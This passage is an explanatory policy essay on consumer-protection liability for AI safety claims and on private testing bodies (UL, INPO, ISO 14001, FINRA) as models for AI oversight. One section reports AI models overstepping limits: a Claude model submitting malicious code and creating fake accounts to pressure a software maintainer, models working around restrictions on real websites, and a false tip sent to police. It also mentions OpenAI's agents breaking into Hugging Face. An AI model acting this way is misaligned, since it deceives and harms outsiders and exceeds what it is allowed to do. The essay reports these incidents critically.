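A company that advertises its safety record can expose itself to legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under FTC policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so a company that says "tests show our product is safe" needs tests that support that conclusion.

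In the dispute over Barclay, a cigarette whose filter worked differently in the testing machine than when a person smoked it, the appeals court agreed that advertising the machine's figure was "although literally true, inherently deceptive". An AI developer could face a similar argument if it advertised a genuine test result that gave customers a false impression of the product.

Only the FTC can enforce the federal act. In 1970 it helped write a model state law that also let consumers sue for damages, and 43 states adopted some version within three years, according to the Department of Justice. Maine's law, which the smokers used against Philip Morris, copies the federal ban almost word for word.

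These laws could also apply to published commitments. A company that tells customers it tests every model before release, but does not, has made a false statement about its products. Deception would be harder to prove if the company had said only that it "may consider" testing, so these laws too can encourage vague wording. However, state laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks limit how little they can say.

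On 30 September 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating possible safety risks from the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. An unnamed source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

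The demands let the FTC gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, and are not accusations. By asking for both incident records and marketing, the agency can compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. The same kind of comparison was a large part of the case against Philip Morris, whose own research contradicted the impression that "light" gave. AI developers' public warnings may help them, but a general warning would not excuse a false statement about a particular safeguard.

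Other claims have already reached court. On 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a judge for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over allegedly inadequate safety measures. The next day a public interest law group sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, calling its conduct an unfair business practice. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day of the FTC's demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

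## When industry-run testing and certification work

Courts and regulators usually punish a misleading safety claim after the harm is done. Some private testing systems have given companies a reason to look for danger earlier, because the people who ran or funded them stood to lose money if a dangerous product or plant passed. Fire insurers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers have built such systems, with mixed results.

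### The insurers who paid for the fires

The 1893 Chicago world's fair was full of electric lights and machinery, which few people yet knew how to install safely. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the installations, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. He then set up a small laboratory, later named Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894 (UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*).

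*Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history, records that two associations of underwriters, or insurers, supported the laboratory financially: the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association. Their members paid when insured buildings burned down. If 10,000 insured buildings contained a fitting that caused one extra fire a year per thousand buildings, and the average claim was $5,000, the fitting would cost insurers $50,000 a year, far more than they could gain from a lenient test. An insurer can raise its premiums to cover a known risk, but it needs an accurate test to know how much to charge.

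This incentive applies only to losses that insurers pay for. Asbestos protected buildings from fire but gave many of the people who worked with it fatal lung disease, and those illnesses cost fire insurers nothing. Insurers also lose more when a dangerous fitting passes a test than when a safe one fails, so they may prefer tests that are too strict.

Most accounts of UL's early success come from UL, and they do not compare fires in buildings with and without approved fittings. The incentives have also changed, because manufacturers now pay for most of the testing and UL Solutions, the commercial part of the organisation, has been a listed company since 2024. Anyone who trusts the UL mark today relies more on UL's reputation and on government audits of its laboratories than on an insurer's interest in preventing fires.

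### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and also recommended strict public rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Nuclear plant owners had a shared interest in preventing the next accident. "We sink or swim together," a utility executive told Claims Journal (2010). The Price-Anderson Act strengthened that interest by requiring the owners of the country's other reactors to help pay, up to a limit, if an accident costs outsiders more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes that this in effect made the plants one another's insurers.

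Companies that share losses need to watch one another, because sharing can weaken each company's own reason to be careful. Suppose 26 utilities split all losses equally, and one of them could prevent an expected $26 million of losses by spending $5 million. It would save only $1 million for itself, so it would have no financial reason to spend the money. The other 25 would save $25 million in total, so they would have a strong reason to inspect its plant and press it to act. In practice, a careless utility could also lose its own plant, which gives it some reason to be careful that this example leaves out.

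The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes INPO's inspections in about 2010. INPO visited each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing the report. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

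INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. About 40% of sites received a 1, 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

INPO's grades also affected insurance premiums. The utilities owned a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and no utility had ever tried.

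A public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), carried out its own inspections and could take away a plant's licence. INPO says in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that if it learns a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the plant's managers so that they can report it, and makes sure the NRC is informed if they do not.

### How well INPO has worked

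US nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since 1979. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have fallen markedly, and that radiation doses and accidents among workers are near their lowest levels on record. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with reducing unexpected shutdowns. But public regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison. In an American Nuclear Society interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

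Peer pressure sometimes worked slowly. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on duty. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. INPO helped get the utility's leaders dismissed the following year.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO, the investigative office of Congress, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes a task force's conclusion that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up earlier warnings. Private and public inspection can therefore fail together, especially when both rely on the same information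 from the plant.

INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, arguing that staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read them. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that the public learned of INPO's findings on Davis-Besse only through a leak. People who live near a plant have to trust the insurer, the other utilities and the NRC to act on what they know.

INPO membership is voluntary, which mattered little while every utility belonged. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the other eight said it was too early to commit to a framework built around larger reactors. A company that has never run a plant has no ratings to protect and may see inspection mainly as a burden.

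### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. It covers procedures, much like the quality system that TÜV Rheinland certified at the breast implant maker PIP, and sets no limit on pollution. A plant usually chooses and pays its own auditor. There was reason to expect little from ISO 14001, because Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had produced no measurable fall in pollution.

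Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American plants, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. For each plant, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking air pollution rules.

Better-run plants may be more likely to seek a certificate, and a simple comparison would then give the certificate credit for differences that already existed. Potoski and Prakash dealt with this in two steps. They first estimated each plant's chance of joining from its size, emissions, inspections and compliance record, mostly from 1995 and 1996, and from local conditions such as the education of nearby residents. They then estimated the effect of certification with an equation of roughly this form:

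share of time in breach = *a* × certified + *b* × earlier record + other measured factors + correction for who joins

The last term allows for unmeasured traits, such as having a conscientious manager, that could affect both joining and compliance. The estimate of *a* was −0.077, which Potoski and Prakash equate to about 25 fewer days in breach per year.

Plants with mixed compliance records were more likely to join than those with the best or worst records. Plants that were in breach about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for plants that had always complied and for those that never had. Certified plants were reported to be in breach 11.4% of the time on average, against 12.5% for the others, a gap of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical correction.

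The correction relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its later compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. But heavy polluters may well find it harder to comply for other reasons. Potoski and Prakash report that their result did not depend on this assumption, but Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) warn in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance* that the usual methods of this kind may not be enough.

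A plant can improve its compliance by fixing its paperwork and still emit as much as before. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined emissions from more than 3,000 American plants and found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others did, again after controlling for past records and for which plants joined.

Their later paper, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), compared up to 159 countries from 1991 to 2005. More certificates were associated with lower sulphur dioxide emissions where environmental rules were lax, but not where they were strict. Water pollution did not fall in either group. The researchers suggest that companies concentrate on pollution that people can see. The American results came from a country with fairly strict rules, so the two sets of findings are not fully consistent, although they concern different pollutants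 and units of comparison.

Newer evidence is inconclusive. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) suggests that encouraging certification might help at large firms. Preliminary research by Canada's standards council linked a 1% rise in certificates with 0.14% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of national output (EVS, *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions*, 2026). That is a correlation between countries, and standards bodies have an interest in finding it.

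Potoski and Prakash think outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, which had none in the 1990s, but they had no direct evidence. They found that plants that the government inspected more often were more likely to join ISO 14001. Certification seems to have helped some companies follow rules that a public agency had already written and was enforcing.

### FINRA's legal powers

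The planned AI standards body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's authority comes from a 1938 statute that let brokers form associations to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Firms that trade with the public must generally belong to such an association, which in practice means FINRA. These firms can't resign and keep trading, whereas Lorillard kept selling cigarettes after it left the Cigarette Advertising Code.

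FINRA writes rules, examines firms and tests the people who work for them. It can fine or expel a firm and bar a person from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers, the largest penalty FINRA had imposed up to then. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes. It also inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals against its penalties, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records in a free database.

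Critics point out that the industry funds FINRA and holds seats on its board, although public members outnumber industry ones. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed the enormous fraud that collapsed in 2008. The SEC also missed it, despite repeated warnings. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to show that about 7% of financial advisers had a history of misconduct, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found others in the industry. This criticism would have been harder to make if FINRA had kept those records confidential.

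Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

AI companies could copy FINRA's structure without its legal basis. Demis Hassabis expects most of the money for a planned AI standards body to come from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The head of Cohere, a smaller developer, accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Federal law bars FINRA's rules from burdening competition unnecessarily, and the SEC considers this before approving them. A purely voluntary AI body would face no such requirement or review, so large developers could write tests that only they can afford to pass.

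### Five conditions for credible private testing

These cases suggest five conditions that make private testing more trustworthy. The random assignment of auditors in Gujarat directly supports one of them, that companies should not choose their own testers.

| Condition | UL in its early years | INPO | ISO 14001 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who pay for testing bear the losses | Yes, for insured fires | Yes, in part | No | Mostly no |
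| The tested company does not choose the tester | In part | Yes | No | Yes |
| The public learns of failures | In part | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Failure has a cost | Lost sales, dearer insurance | Higher premiums, pressure from peers | Loss of the certificate | Fines and bans |
| A public body can step in | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the systems fully met every condition, but one safeguard can partly make up for another. For example, INPO does not publish its grades, but it shares them with an insurer that can raise the premium.

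AI testing does badly on the first condition. Developers, governments and donors pay for it, while others may be harmed, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, which also arranges insurance, comes closest to UL's original model. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that sell to the state. Such cover would work better for frequent, moderate losses than for a catastrophe. An insurer cannot pay out more than it has, so losses beyond that amount give it no extra reason to be careful.

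Developers could also agree to pay for one another's accidents. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* treats the nuclear industry as a blueprint because an accident at one AI firm could likewise harm the rest. There are fewer frontier AI companies than the 26 utilities that belonged to INPO, which would make peer inspection easier to organise. But most utilities had little to fear from a visiting engineer from a distant power company. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

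Developers still largely choose their testers, whereas INPO puts together its own teams. A standards body could assign evaluators in the same way if its members gave up their power to refuse them.

A bad result has milder consequences for an AI developer than it would for a nuclear plant or a broker. It may lead to bad publicity, a lawsuit or a fine, but no insurer raises every developer's premium after a failed evaluation.

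Public bodies can already act in some cases, as the European Commission can on general-purpose models under the AI Act. But no US federal agency has general licensing power over AI like the NRC's power over reactors.

### What tests of Claude exposed in 2026

AI testing has done better than INPO at making failures public. Anthropic and one other organisation published damaging findings about Anthropic's models in October 2026.

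In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic's own *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

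Anthropic also reviewed its own testing and daily use of Claude. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

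These reports are good evidence that testing can reveal failures a developer would rather not have. They also show that the tests exposed outsiders to risk. The software maintainer and the police had not agreed to take part. Fortune reported that Philadelphia's police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay before they heard about it "unacceptable".

Although Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, so similar failures may be harder to find before release. Anthropic also made that decision itself, whereas a nuclear plant that found a serious fault would have to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its remedy was adequate.

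### When a weak test is better than none

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that even a weak test finds some dangers. The risk is that it makes a better rule less likely. In the invented market of 1,000 products, 200 of which were harmful, the lax test caught 40 harmful products and the strict test caught 180. Suppose that if the industry does nothing, there is a 50% chance that a law will impose the strict test. On average that would catch 90 harmful products. If the industry adopts the lax test and the chance of a law becomes *p*, the average is

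40 × (1 − *p*) + 180 × *p* = 40 + 140*p*

This is more than 90 as long as *p* stays above about 36%. The lax test therefore still helps if it lowers the chance of a law from 50% to 40%, but does harm if it lowers the chance to 30%.

The answer also depends on how likely the law was to begin with. If the chance was below 22%, doing nothing would catch fewer than 40 harmful products on average, and the lax test would be better even if it ruled out a law. This may explain much of the disagreement over the White House accord, which people have good reason to welcome if they think Congress was never going to act and to oppose if they think a law was close. The calculation leaves out the false confidence that a lax certificate can create, which would count against the lax test however likely the law was.

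The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes two cases in which voluntary oversight replaced rules and failed. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess much of their own risk. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices. In the second case, electricity companies that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan, and the US Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

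The inquiry concluded that self-policing should supplement public regulation, not replace it. American nuclear power has worked roughly that way since 1979, but the arrangement may be weakening. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) describes a meeting where former NRC officials and others worried that the dismissal of a commissioner and the loss of experienced staff had damaged the agency's independence. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive" than the agency's own. He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections.
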